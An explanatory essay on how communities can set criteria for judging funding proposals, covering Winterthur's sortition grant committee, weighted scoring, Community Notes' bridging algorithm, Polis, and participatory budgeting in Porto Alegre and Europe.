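# Community-Defined Evaluation Criteria: Bridging Algorithms, Participatory Budgeting and Deliberation

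## What it means for a community to set the criteria

Community-defined evaluation criteria are standards for judging projects, set by the people whose lives the projects change and not only by a funder or a panel of experts. The question of who sets these standards arises wherever there are more proposals than resources to carry them out, as with arts grants, city budgets, research funding and development aid. An evaluator is any person, body, formula or model that scores or ranks projects. A criterion is a quality the evaluator judges, such as a project's reach or cost, and a criterion's weight is how much it counts towards the overall score. The affected community is everyone whose life the projects change, whether or not they take part, though who belongs to it is often disputed.

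*Participatory Grantmaking* (Wojcik, Ford and colleagues, 2020) reports critics' objection that conventional grantmaking reflects the preferences of a small circle of foundation staff and board members. Funders are also under pressure from the number of applications. Competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation, the country's public research funder, have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share that win money has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026). Funders have begun to look to AI models for help with reviewing, which also requires criteria.

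### Five choices

Any evaluation requires five decisions: which projects to consider, which criteria to apply, how to score a project on each criterion, how much weight to give each criterion, and how to combine several people's judgments. A grant programme in Winterthur, Switzerland, made all five openly, and *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) records each step. Yang helped design the process, and Scheurer works for the foundation that funds it. Every year the foundation recruits a committee by sortition (selection by lot). For the 2025 round, the organisers drew 250 residents from the municipal register; 42 accepted and 38 stayed on. The applications they considered included Vélo volant, a CHF 14,893 proposal to take the city's puppet theatre into the neighbourhoods by bicycle.

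Vélo volant first had to get onto the list. The call accepted requests for CHF 3,000 to CHF 40,000 and received 121 projects. A festival that needed CHF 60,000 would have been excluded before anyone judged it. Other funders narrow the list by machine. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) notes that La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to pick out proposals with little chance of success and has people check the rejections quickly.

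In November 2024 the committee's members met for a day and a half and wrote the criteria themselves, as eight "impact fields" that described what they wanted the money to achieve. The organisers printed the fields in the call for applications, so the puppet theatre knew the criteria before applying. Projects that fitted none of the fields were still eligible.

Before reviewing any proposals, each member weighted the eight fields by distributing 15 points among them. Curiosity and learning received the most weight overall at 19%, followed by community and connection at 18%, and tradition and history received the least at 6%. The members also chose what share of the budget to allocate by the fields and what share by their personal votes. Their answers for the fields ranged from 20% to 80%, and the average was so close to half that they split the money evenly.

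The members scored the projects on 1 March 2025. In the morning they worked in groups, one for each field, discussing the projects and giving points to those that served the field best. Fields with more weight had larger groups and more points to give. Vélo volant received 26 points. In the afternoon each member present spread 20 points over at least three projects that they personally wanted. Seventeen people gave Vélo volant a total of 37 points.

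The last step was to turn the points into a list of winners. Most programmes of this kind use the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Winterthur used a variant of the Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend only on projects that voter supports. A project can win only if its supporters' shares together cover its cost. In Winterthur, half of the CHF 380,000 was divided equally among the members, a little over CHF 5,000 each. The other half was divided among the fields in proportion to their weights, so the field of curiosity and learning received about CHF 36,000 and the field of tradition and history about CHF 11,000. Vélo volant, one of the 43 funded projects, needed money from both the personal votes and the group points to cover its cost.

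With almost the same sum, the greedy rule funded only 35 projects when Yang and Scheurer applied it to the personal votes alone, and 33 when they applied it to the group points alone. These comparisons change both the input and the rule, so they do not isolate the rule's effect, but they show that the winners can change after everyone has finished judging.

### From scores to a total

Many evaluators use a simpler method than Winterthur's, the weighted sum. *QOC DAO* (2025), a design for organisations that take decisions partly by software, provides the notation: each option k has a score e(k, j) between 0 and 100 on each criterion j, and each criterion has a weight w(j). If the weights add up to 100%, the total for option k is

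S(k) = w(0)·e(k, 0) + w(1)·e(k, 1) + … + w(m)·e(k, m)

The separation permits a division of labour, in which people supply the criteria and weights while an AI model supplies the scores.

A UK government guide from May 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives an example in which a modest change in the weights reverses the ranking of the top two options.

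| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Total, first weights | Total, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| Option C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| First weights | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15% | | |
| Revised weights | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% | | |

C overtakes A even though nobody's opinion of either option has changed. The guide also warns against setting weights by importance alone. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should carry little weight because it cannot help a buyer choose between them. The guide recommends "swing weighting", in which each criterion's weight reflects how much the gap between the best and worst options matters.

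A preference function is the rule evaluators use to combine scores on several criteria into one overall score. A weighted sum is one possible form. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. This allows for thresholds, such as a minimum safety score below which a project fails regardless of its other scores, and for criteria that matter more in combination.

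Evaluators who share criteria may still combine them differently. At the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers scored papers on contribution, soundness and presentation. Using a simplified model of the process, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if all reviewers had combined those scores in the same way. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, find that peer review generally has no explicit rule connecting the criteria to a reviewer's recommendation, or the recommendations to the final decision. A community that publishes its criteria without saying how to weigh them therefore leaves part of the decision to individual evaluators.

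Reviewers also disagree a good deal about individual projects. Across 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, where 1 would mean complete agreement on the ranking. Members of the funding panels, who had read the reviews, reached 0.38. Funders average scores for this reason, and the researchers did the same with AI models prompted with the funders' own criteria. The best model's averaged scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average. The model was given only two sections of each application and was small enough to run offline, so the result is a poor guide to the strongest current models.

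### Where a community can enter

A community can write the criteria, as the Winterthur committee did, or set their weights. It can judge projects directly, with votes or points. It can also supply judgments from which someone else infers the criteria. Kitch and Shah, for example, collect cases in which evaluators gave both criterion scores and an overall score, and estimate the preference function that connects them.

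- Bridging-based ranking orders items by approval from people who usually disagree with each other; Community Notes, the system on the social platform X in which users rate explanatory notes on posts, does this with a consensus score (its "note intercept"), the part of an item's ratings that the raters' viewpoints do not explain.
- Participatory budgeting is a process in which residents propose projects and decide which of them a public budget will pay for.
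- A citizens' assembly, a panel that organisers recruit by sortition and that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations, can write and weight criteria for others to apply.
- A model can learn a community's criteria from its past judgments and apply them to new projects.

Real programmes mix these. Winterthur's, for example, combines participatory budgeting with a citizens' assembly. All of them are open to capture, in which the organisers or part of the community control the criteria, or how they are applied, against the interests of the rest. Capture can happen at any of the five choices. For example, an organiser can keep unwelcome projects off the list without changing the criteria.

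### Stated and implicit criteria

A stated criterion is written down before the judging starts. An implicit criterion shapes judgments without being written down, and a vote on projects always involves such criteria. The 17 people who gave their own points to Vélo volant may have liked puppets, wanted something in their own quarter, or thought the price fair, but readers can't infer these reasons from the total of 37 points.

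Voters also do not always know which standard to apply. In Winterthur's 2024 round, several members were unsure whether to follow their own taste or to judge on behalf of the city. In 2025, some members voted tactically. They were less likely to give personal points in the afternoon to projects that had drawn more group support than the projects' earlier ratings would predict, and one member reported striking out every project with very high group votes. Yang and Scheurer suggest that members withheld points from projects that already seemed safe. If so, the votes partly reflected whether a project still needed help rather than its merit, and anyone who infers a community's values from its votes has to allow for that.

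Written criteria can change which applicants advance. Wojcik and colleagues compared two reviews of applications to a US competition for projects using city health data. In one, two specialists scored each application against a seven-item rubric that included innovation, feasibility and a focus on rural or underrepresented communities. In the other, 17 staff of the Urban Institute, the research organisation that ran the competition, worked without a rubric and put star stickers on the letters they would recommend. The organisers had blacked out identifying details in these letters. Of 14 small organisations, with budgets under $5 million, 21% passed the rubric review and 43% passed the sticker vote.

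That is three organisations against six. The two reviews also differed in the reviewers' expertise and in whether they could talk while judging, so the rubric may not be the cause. None of the judges lived in the places the projects would serve. The result is still a reason to doubt that a written standard will be neutral, since this one included an item meant to favour overlooked communities.

AI evaluators have implicit criteria too. Thorne and colleagues added known faults to six real engineering and physical sciences proposals and had language models review them under the funder's official guidelines. The models mostly missed faults of clarity. Human evaluators found the models' comments largely valid but focused more on checking compliance than on judging the proposal as a whole. The sample is small, but it shows that a model given the funder's criteria can still weight them in ways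 nobody chose.

### Consultation, standard-setting and decision

Consulting a community means asking for its opinion. Letting it set the standard means binding the evaluator to its criteria or weights, and letting it decide means giving it the choice of projects. Public descriptions often blur these arrangements, though urban planners have long discussed the differences. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight degrees of participation in US federal programmes by how much power citizens had over the result. Consultation is fourth from the bottom because it offers no assurance that anyone will act on what citizens say. Placation is one rung higher: citizens advise, but officials keep the right to decide. A panel whose criteria the staff may set aside belongs on that rung, however carefully it has worked. Citizens hold a majority of the decision-making seats only near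 the top of the ladder.

Arnstein also shows how control over the list of options can make the rest of the process meaningless. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women answered without knowing what else was possible, and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. Arnstein argues that they might not have ranked the playgrounds so high if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was an option.

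A community can also move from choosing who receives funding to setting its general direction. LA2050, a grants competition in Los Angeles, at first let residents choose which nonprofit organisations received money. *An L.A. Program Takes a Unique Approach to Participatory Grantmaking* (2022) reports that in 2022 the competition instead asked them which of 31 issues the funding should focus on, and more than 8,000 people voted. Participatory grantmaking in the fuller sense covers both roles. Fund for Global Human Rights' *What is participatory grantmaking?* lists defining the criteria and awarding the grants as separate steps in a process that gives the affected community the power to decide whom and what to fund.

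A community can influence a decision by setting the criteria, even if it doesn't make the decision itself. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for UK officials, treats scoring as an aid that indicates which option to choose if the decision makers keep to the preferences they stated earlier. If the scoring uses the community's criteria, their influence depends on whether officials must follow the ranking, or at least explain why they have not.

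### Slow and diffuse benefits

A slow benefit mostly arrives years after the decision. A diffuse benefit is small for each person but reaches many people. Planting street trees may bring both. An evaluator that relies on measurable short-run results tends to underrate such benefits, because most of a slow benefit does not yet exist when the evaluator measures it, and a diffuse one may be too small for any one person to notice.

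In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, Natsios (2010) argues from experience as head of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, that the aid programmes easiest to measure transform a country least, and that pressure for quick, countable results shifts money towards them. Vaccinations can be counted almost at once, but a health ministry that can run its own vaccinations takes years to build. When USAID planned a network of clinics in Afghanistan in late 2001, its health staff expected no measurable results for at least six or seven years. By 2008, mortality among children under five had fallen by 26%. A review after two years would have missed most of whatever the clinics contributed.

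Natsios also cites health's share of US foreign aid, which rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. This is weaker evidence because, as Natsios acknowledges, health programmes also have political appeal and no organised opponents, and the budget figures don't show how much of the rise is due to ease of measurement.

Part of the bias comes from how people compare options. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made managerial, policy and consumer decisions. Some qualities of the options were given as numbers and others were not. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *To sway someone's decision, use numbers*, people gave more weight to the numbers when the trade-off was hard. Chang and colleagues attribute this to figures being easy to compare. A grant panel that sees attendance figures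 beside a paragraph about long-term trust faces a similar choice.

Adding a criterion for long-term benefit does not solve the problem by itself. Wang and colleagues place expected impact among the criteria that lack reliable evidence at the time of decision. Reviewers in doubt may give most projects similar middling marks, and a criterion on which all projects score alike does not affect their order in a weighted sum, whatever its weight. A community could put 40% of the weight on benefits to the next generation and still get a ranking that attendance and cost decide. Swing weighting would make this worse because it lowers the weight of any criterion on which the projects look alike, and they may look alike only because nobody yet knows how they differ.

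## Bridging-based ranking: scoring by agreement across divides

A vote total shows the number of supporters but not how they differ from one another. Vélo volant's 17 supporters may have been a cross-section of the Winterthur committee or a bloc that votes alike on everything. Bridging-based ranking would give more weight to support from a cross-section.

In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) made the case for using the method on social media. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube largely rank posts by predicted engagement (clicks, comments and viewing time). Ovadya argues that this rewards politicians and journalists for being divisive. A bridging system would reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. Given two articles about immigration, it would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other over the one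 that leaves users ranting. The systems now in use measure only whether people with different rating histories approve of the same item.

Unlike majority approval, bridging doesn't let one large faction carry an item by itself. It also differs from compromise, which changes a proposal so that each side gets part of what it wants. A bridging rule ranks proposals as they are, so the winner may contain no concessions to anyone. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind X's system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues give the example of a note pointing out that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict. People on both sides can accept that note, even though it isn't a compromise between their views.

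The scoring uses only people's ratings and never checks whether a note is accurate. In *Birdwatch* (2022), the Twitter team's account of the original algorithm, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. A prejudice common to left and right would pass a bridging test. Baxter and colleagues reply that people who have disagreed strongly in the past tend to agree only on notes that are very accurate. Emerging research cited in *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of the system across languages, gives this some outside support by finding that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains.

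### How Community Notes calculates a score

Twitter, now X, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write the notes as well as rating them, as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + consensus score + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global average reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how far they depart from it. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a position on a line centered on zero. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. A note's consensus score is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the raters' leniency and the viewpoints.

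Suppose that the global average is 0.2 and that a note has a consensus score of 0.4 and a viewpoint of +0.4. For a rater of average leniency with a viewpoint of +0.5, the model predicts 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. For an equally lenient rater at −0.5, it predicts 0.4. The model attributes the gap to viewpoint, and only the note's consensus score counts towards showing the note.

Nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right. A fitting procedure adjusts all the numbers together to bring the predictions close to the actual ratings, and raters who have judged the same notes alike end up near each other on the line. The procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

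sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global average² + leniency² + consensus score²) + 0.03 × (rater viewpoint² + note viewpoint²)

The penalties keep a handful of ratings from producing extreme estimates. Because the penalty on the consensus score is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the model attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint first. A note that only one side likes therefore gets a strong viewpoint and a modest consensus score. A high consensus score requires support from raters on different parts of the line.

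In the 2022 version, X labelled a note helpful if its consensus score was at least 0.40 and not helpful if the score was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between stayed at "needs more ratings". A note needed at least five ratings to enter the calculation, and a rater needed to have made at least ten ratings. The system ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored poorly. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

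According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X has since added separate models for topics and for groups of raters, and a rule that a published note's viewpoint must lie within 0.5 of zero. All of these models still place viewpoints on a single line.

### Two proposals with 80% approval

A small example shows how the score differs from a vote count. It leaves out the penalties and the raters' leniency, and includes the global average in the score. Eight raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and two have +0.5. All eight approve of proposal A, but neither of the other two does. Six of the eight approve of proposal B, as do both of the others.

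| | Approval at −0.5 | Approval at +0.5 | Overall approval | Score at viewpoint zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Proposal B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.875 |

The score comes from drawing a straight line through the approval rates and reading its height at viewpoint zero. For A, the line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so it crosses zero at 0.5. For B, it rises from 0.75 to 1 and crosses at 0.875. (Since these scores include the global average, they are not comparable with X's threshold of 0.40.)

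When the two groups are equally far from zero, as they are here, the score is the average of their approval rates, regardless of group size. One of the two raters at +0.5 could therefore raise A's score by 0.25 by changing their rating, while one of the eight raters at −0.5 could lower it by only 0.0625.

The scores depend on where zero lies. Suppose the same ten people cast the same votes, but everyone sits 0.3 further to the right, with eight raters at −0.2 and two at +0.8. The average viewpoint is now zero, and both proposals score 0.80, the same as their raw approval. The bridging effect has disappeared, although nobody has changed their mind and the groups are as far apart as before. In the full model, the penalties determine where zero falls. Without them, the procedure could shift every rater along the line and adjust the consensus scores to match, without changing any prediction.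 A community that adopted this method would therefore leave part of the balance between its factions to a technical setting.

### Polis and agreement between groups

Polis, an online consultation tool best known for its use in Taiwan, takes a different route. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software sorts them into opinion groups according to how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the nonprofit behind the tool, gives the formula for finding statements that all groups support. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

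(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. If the eight raters and the two raters in the example form separate groups, proposal A gets 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.225 and proposal B gets 7/10 × 3/4 = 0.525. Because of the added 1 and 2, a group with no votes gets an estimate of 1/2, and a few votes move the estimate less than many do. A group of two who both oppose a proposal gets an estimate of 1/4, while a group of 20 who all oppose it gets 1/22.

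Multiplying penalizes uneven support across groups more than averaging does. With three groups of 100 people, a statement backed by 75 members of each group scores about 0.41. A statement backed by everyone in two groups and 25 people in the third has the same average support, 75%, but scores only about 0.25. The Project intends for a single small group, if united, to be able to keep a statement from scoring highly even when all the other groups back it unanimously.

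This measure requires a method for choosing the groups, much as Community Notes requires one for setting the position of zero. If the software treated all ten raters in the example as one group, A and B would both score 9/12. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

### What happened when X switched

Birdwatch began with a simpler rule that counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. A faction that supplied enough of the raters could meet that standard alone. In December 2021 the Twitter team surveyed 7,387 users, using 38 notes, to compare this rule with several alternatives. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The bridging notes also scored higher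 on perceived helpfulness, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to select their algorithm, so its lead is probably somewhat overstated. In a second survey the following April, with 15,935 respondents and different notes, the effect was about 26%, and the team did not test the 84% rule again. Later experiments on the live platform found that people who saw notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or repost those posts. These experiments compared showing a note with showing none, so they are evidence for notes in general.

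On 28 February 2022 the platform replaced the old rule with the bridging algorithm and announced the change to contributors in a banner. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. They built a network of who rated whose notes helpful or unhelpful. Alignment, which measures how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps, fell from 0.740 to 0.649, but antagonism, the share of interactions that were negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390.

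One possible reason for the harshness is that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus. Marking a note unhelpful is an easy way to do that, since one obvious flaw justifies it, whereas a careful "helpful" rating requires checking the sources.

Better notes would be a stronger argument for the change, but the evidence for them is thin. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), and a sample of this size could easily miss a real improvement. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes. The contributor population was growing at the time, although the network results held when Bertani and colleagues restricted the later period to people who were also active in the earlier one.

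The new rule also labelled a smaller share of notes than the old one. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that of 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025, 7.9% were labelled helpful, 4.0% were labelled not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Nearly 60% of individual ratings were "helpful", so a general reluctance to approve notes does not explain why so few were labelled helpful.

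Some undecided notes divided their raters, and others received hardly any ratings. The second problem affects notes in Greek. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. The shortfall came from a lack of raters, not from deeper disagreement among Greek speakers.

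The Community Notes team sees a low publication rate as partly a sign of high standards, because many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written. Keith Coleman, who leads the product, also defends withholding correct notes unless both sides support them. He argues that a note readers think is biased will not inform them and may reduce their trust in notes that would have informed them.

Bridging has had a weaker test on ordinary posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,386 people used a browser extension around the 2024 US election. The extension either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. One ranking, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Across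 the five rankings, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This included a narrowing of about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Two rankings produced significant reductions individually, but Diverse Approval did not. It also relied on predicted approval, so it did not test what happens when opposed groups actually endorse the same thing.

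### Does bridging reward the bland?

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) objects to an early version of Ovadya's proposal, arguing that a system optimised for agreement would soften public debate and push some opinions out of it. Climate campaigners, for example, might tone down alarming news to win over people who would prefer not to hear it. Clyde argues that extreme positions sometimes move a society forward, and that democracy depends on carrying on despite disagreements, including those that nobody ever resolves.

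The Community Notes team answers that most of the notes people see concern controversial subjects such as elections, immigration and abortion. But the team also says that the notes that succeed on these subjects are often narrow corrections of fact, such as the date of a video. A bridging rule can evidently handle divisive topics much better than divisive positions on those topics, and the positions are Clyde's concern.

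Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral. Ranking by engagement favours provocation, and showing the newest posts first favours whoever posts most. Ovadya would have a citizens' assembly, drawn from the people affected, choose what to reward. Ovadya also accepts that heavy-handed bridging could hamper activism, and that a platform may need other measures to promote important information over material that is "bridge-building but frivolous". With these substantial concessions, Ovadya treats agreement as one value among several and leaves others to decide how much weight it gets.

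### A veto without a majority

The same arithmetic can help a minority with a just complaint. Suppose the two of the ten raters at +0.5 live on a street that floods. They propose a drain, and the other eight vote against it because they would rather spend the money elsewhere. The drain has 20% approval, but its bridging score is 0.5, the same as that of proposal A, which everyone except these two supported. If two of the eight also voted for the drain, it would have 40% approval and a score of 0.625, and would rank above A.

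So the minority does better under bridging than in a straight vote, but it mostly gains the power to hold back what others want. To get its own project funded, it still has to persuade some of the people who are comfortable with things as they are. A rule that treats the two groups symmetrically counts opposition to a drain the same way whether people oppose it because it wastes money or because the water never reaches their own door. Under the Method of Equal Shares, the two residents could pay for a cheap enough drain from their own shares of the budget without anyone's permission.

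The filtering of raters adds to the worry, because under the 2022 rules a rater who kept disagreeing with the provisional results could lose all influence over the final ones, even if they were right. Andreou and Sirivianos cite other recent work arguing that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to adopt the majority's view. That work proposes giving weight to people whose ratings have proved reliable, whether or not they agree with everyone else.

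Polis offers a partial remedy by showing participants the statements most representative of each group alongside those that all groups support, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains. A minority's complaint then stays visible even if other groups never support it. Its effect still depends on how decision makers use these statements.

### The divisions that one line leaves out

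A bridging score measures agreement only across the divisions included in its model, and Community Notes models just one. In 2022 there were practical reasons for this, since the data were sparse and adding a second dimension reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. The team expected to add dimensions as the system grew, but the production system still uses one, even though it is now far larger.

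Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to nearly 213 million ratings with two dimensions. The first corresponds to left and right. They interpret the second, largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. Including it improved predictions of ratings the model had not been fitted to, while a third dimension added little. Two people with the same politics may differ sharply in how far they trust a health agency. If both endorse a note about vaccines, they have bridged a real disagreement, but the one-dimensional model places them at the same point, so the note gets no credit for it.

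They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, and the two-dimensional model also gave them low consensus scores, so the gap doesn't show that X wrongly suppressed them. But a one-dimensional model hides the difference between a note that people at one end of the second dimension strongly support and a note with little appeal to anyone. Andreou and Sirivianos argue for a model with more than one axis, but leave open whether notes with such one-sided support should appear.

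For a city or a grant fund, the division that matters most may be between tenants and homeowners, or between the city centre and the outskirts, rather than between left and right. A fitted model will find whichever split best explains its ratings, which depends partly on what people were asked to rate.

### Rating projects and criteria

The best reason for trusting cross-group agreement on notes doesn't apply to projects. Opponents can agree on the date of a video because there is a fact to converge on, but no comparable fact settles whether a puppet theatre on bicycles deserves CHF 14,893. People judge a project partly by whether they expect it to work, and partly by taste, self-interest and ideas of fairness. Two rival neighbourhoods might both support a new road because it takes traffic away from them, while the cars end up in a third neighbourhood where hardly anyone votes. Their agreement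 would be genuine, but an evaluator could learn little from it about the road's effect on the affected community as a whole.

Projects also compete for money, whereas X can show every note that passes its test. A consensus score doesn't account for cost, so a fund would still need something like the greedy rule or the Method of Equal Shares to select winners from the scores. A fixed threshold would be a poor substitute. If Winterthur's 121 applications had divided in the same proportions as X's notes, about ten would have passed and 107 would have remained undecided, while the committee funded 43 that year. The undecided projects would have received no money, whereas an undecided note only leaves a post unchanged. Ranking projects by score would at least avoid denying them money because they were undecided.

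Data would be scarcer too. The raters in the two-dimensional study had made about 200 ratings each. If all 38 members of the Winterthur committee had rated every application, they would have produced 4,598 ratings. That is enough for a rough fit, but the main division it found might only reflect which projects happened to apply that year. In an open online vote, most people would rate far fewer applications, and a project that helps many people slightly might get too few ratings for a reliable score. A small fund could instead fix the groups in advance, such as by neighbourhood or age, and average the approval rates across them, which residents could check by hand. The organisers would then choose which divisions count, and coordinated raters could try to fake agreement under either method.

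A bridging rule used to choose the criteria themselves will tend to pick ones that barely distinguish between projects. Almost everyone will approve of "benefits the community", but it hardly helps when all the projects claim to do so. "Gives priority to the poorest districts" would separate the projects, and some groups may reject it for that reason. Polis-style voting is more useful here if the statements describe concrete trade-offs, such as whether to fund one large project or ten small ones. Even then, groups that agree on the criteria may want to weight them in opposite ways.

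A community could treat the consensus score as one criterion in a weighted sum, alongside need or long-term benefit, and decide openly how much it should count. If agreement counted for 30% and need for 70%, the drain on the flooded street could outrank a project that everybody mildly likes.

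## Participatory budgeting: giving residents a share of the money

In the 1990s the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre used a weighted sum of this kind to divide public money among its districts. Need was one of the criteria, and a council made up mostly of elected residents set the weights. The Workers' Party, which had won the city's 1988 election, introduced the process in 1989 to break with a system in which politicians steered money towards wealthy areas. At first there was little to distribute. Wages took up about 96% of the city's revenue that year, and the city completed none of the 42 kilometres of paving it had planned for the neighbourhoods. At one meeting the following year, there were 25 officials and 16 residents. Higher property taxes and larger transfers from the state and federal governments then helped raise investment to 17% of the budget by 1992.

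### How Porto Alegre divided its paving

*Participatory Economic Democracy in Action* (Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell, 2012) describes the yearly cycle as it ran until 2001. From March to June, open assemblies in each of 16 districts chose investment priorities, such as sewers, housing or paving, and elected members to a citywide budget council. City Hall decided how much the city could invest in total. The council picked three priorities for the whole city, then divided the money among the districts. City Hall's two representatives on the 48-member council could speak but not vote.

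The council used three criteria to divide the money for each service: how much the district lacked the service, how many people lived there, and how high a priority its residents had given it. Each district received a grade on each criterion. Its points were the weighted sum of these grades, and its share of the money matched its share of all the points. In 1997, when the city had 20 kilometres of street paving to distribute, need and priority each had a weight of 3 and population a weight of 2. The results for two contrasting districts were as follows.

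| | Need (weight 3) | Population (weight 2) | Priority (weight 3) | Points | Paving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremo Sul | 4 | 1 | 4 | 26 | 1,985 m |
| Centro | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 840 m |

In Extremo Sul, a district of about 20,600 people, 80% of the streets needed paving. It earned 26 of the 262 points awarded across the city, or 9.9%. Centro had about 293,000 people and almost no unpaved streets, and its assembly had not made paving a priority. It still received 840 metres of paving, mostly because of its large population. In a weighted sum, a high grade on one criterion can make up for low grades on the others. But Extremo Sul received more than 30 times as much paving per resident as Centro.

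The council could revise the weights each year. For the 1998 budget it raised both need and priority to 4 and left population at 2. With the grades in the table, those weights would have given Extremo Sul 34 points and Centro 12. By 2018 the weights were 5 for priority, 4 for need and 2 for population, so residents' priorities counted for more than their measured need. By then the rules also limited most funding to each district's own top four priorities, which would have excluded Centro's paving.

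Residents shared control of the process with city officials, who coordinated the council's meetings, set the agenda and had better access to information. The city government also wrote separate technical criteria that proposed works had to meet. But lower-income households were overrepresented among the people who helped set the weights. In 2002, households earning up to four times the minimum wage accounted for 69% of those attending the main assemblies and 50% of the council, compared with 44% of all households in the city.

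The priorities changed as the city met them. Basic sanitation was usually at or near the top of the list in the 1990s but had largely dropped off it by 2000, after the city extended its water and sewer networks. Housing remained a leading priority because the city made much less progress on it. When a financial crisis began in 2000, the city fell behind on its promises, and the share of planned works it had finished or started fell from about 95% in the late 1990s to 68% at its lowest. The Workers' Party lost power in 2004. *Porto Alegre*, a World Resources Institute case study, later reported that political support had declined and that the city's leaders at the time had suspended the process.

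### The European form and its eligibility check

More than 2,700 governments had adopted some version of participatory budgeting by the time of that case study, but many kept only part of the original. *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025) reports that Poland now has over half of Europe's schemes and that the law requires every major Polish city to run one. *Participatory budgeting in Europe* (McDonough, 2026) describes the usual European form as four stages: residents submit ideas, officials check whether they are eligible, the public votes, and the city delivers the winners. The money mostly goes to one-off projects and is often a small part of the city's budget. Residents spend less time deliberating than residents did in Porto Alegre, and they usually don't help write a formula for need.

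The eligibility check is itself a set of criteria. In South Dublin, where the council lets one local area a year decide how to spend €300,000, a project must be new, must fit within the budget, must be deliverable within a calendar year and must not qualify for the council's existing funding schemes. These sound like administrative details, but they favour some benefits over others. The first rule excludes repairs to things residents already have, and the one-year limit excludes anything slow to build. (Some of the winners took several years anyway.)

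A team of council staff applies these rules. Over the life of the scheme, residents have submitted 1,125 ideas. Only about one in nine (126) reached the ballot, and about half of those (62) won funding. The other 999 were eliminated before the vote, though some may have been duplicates or ideas that residents merged rather than rejections on merit.

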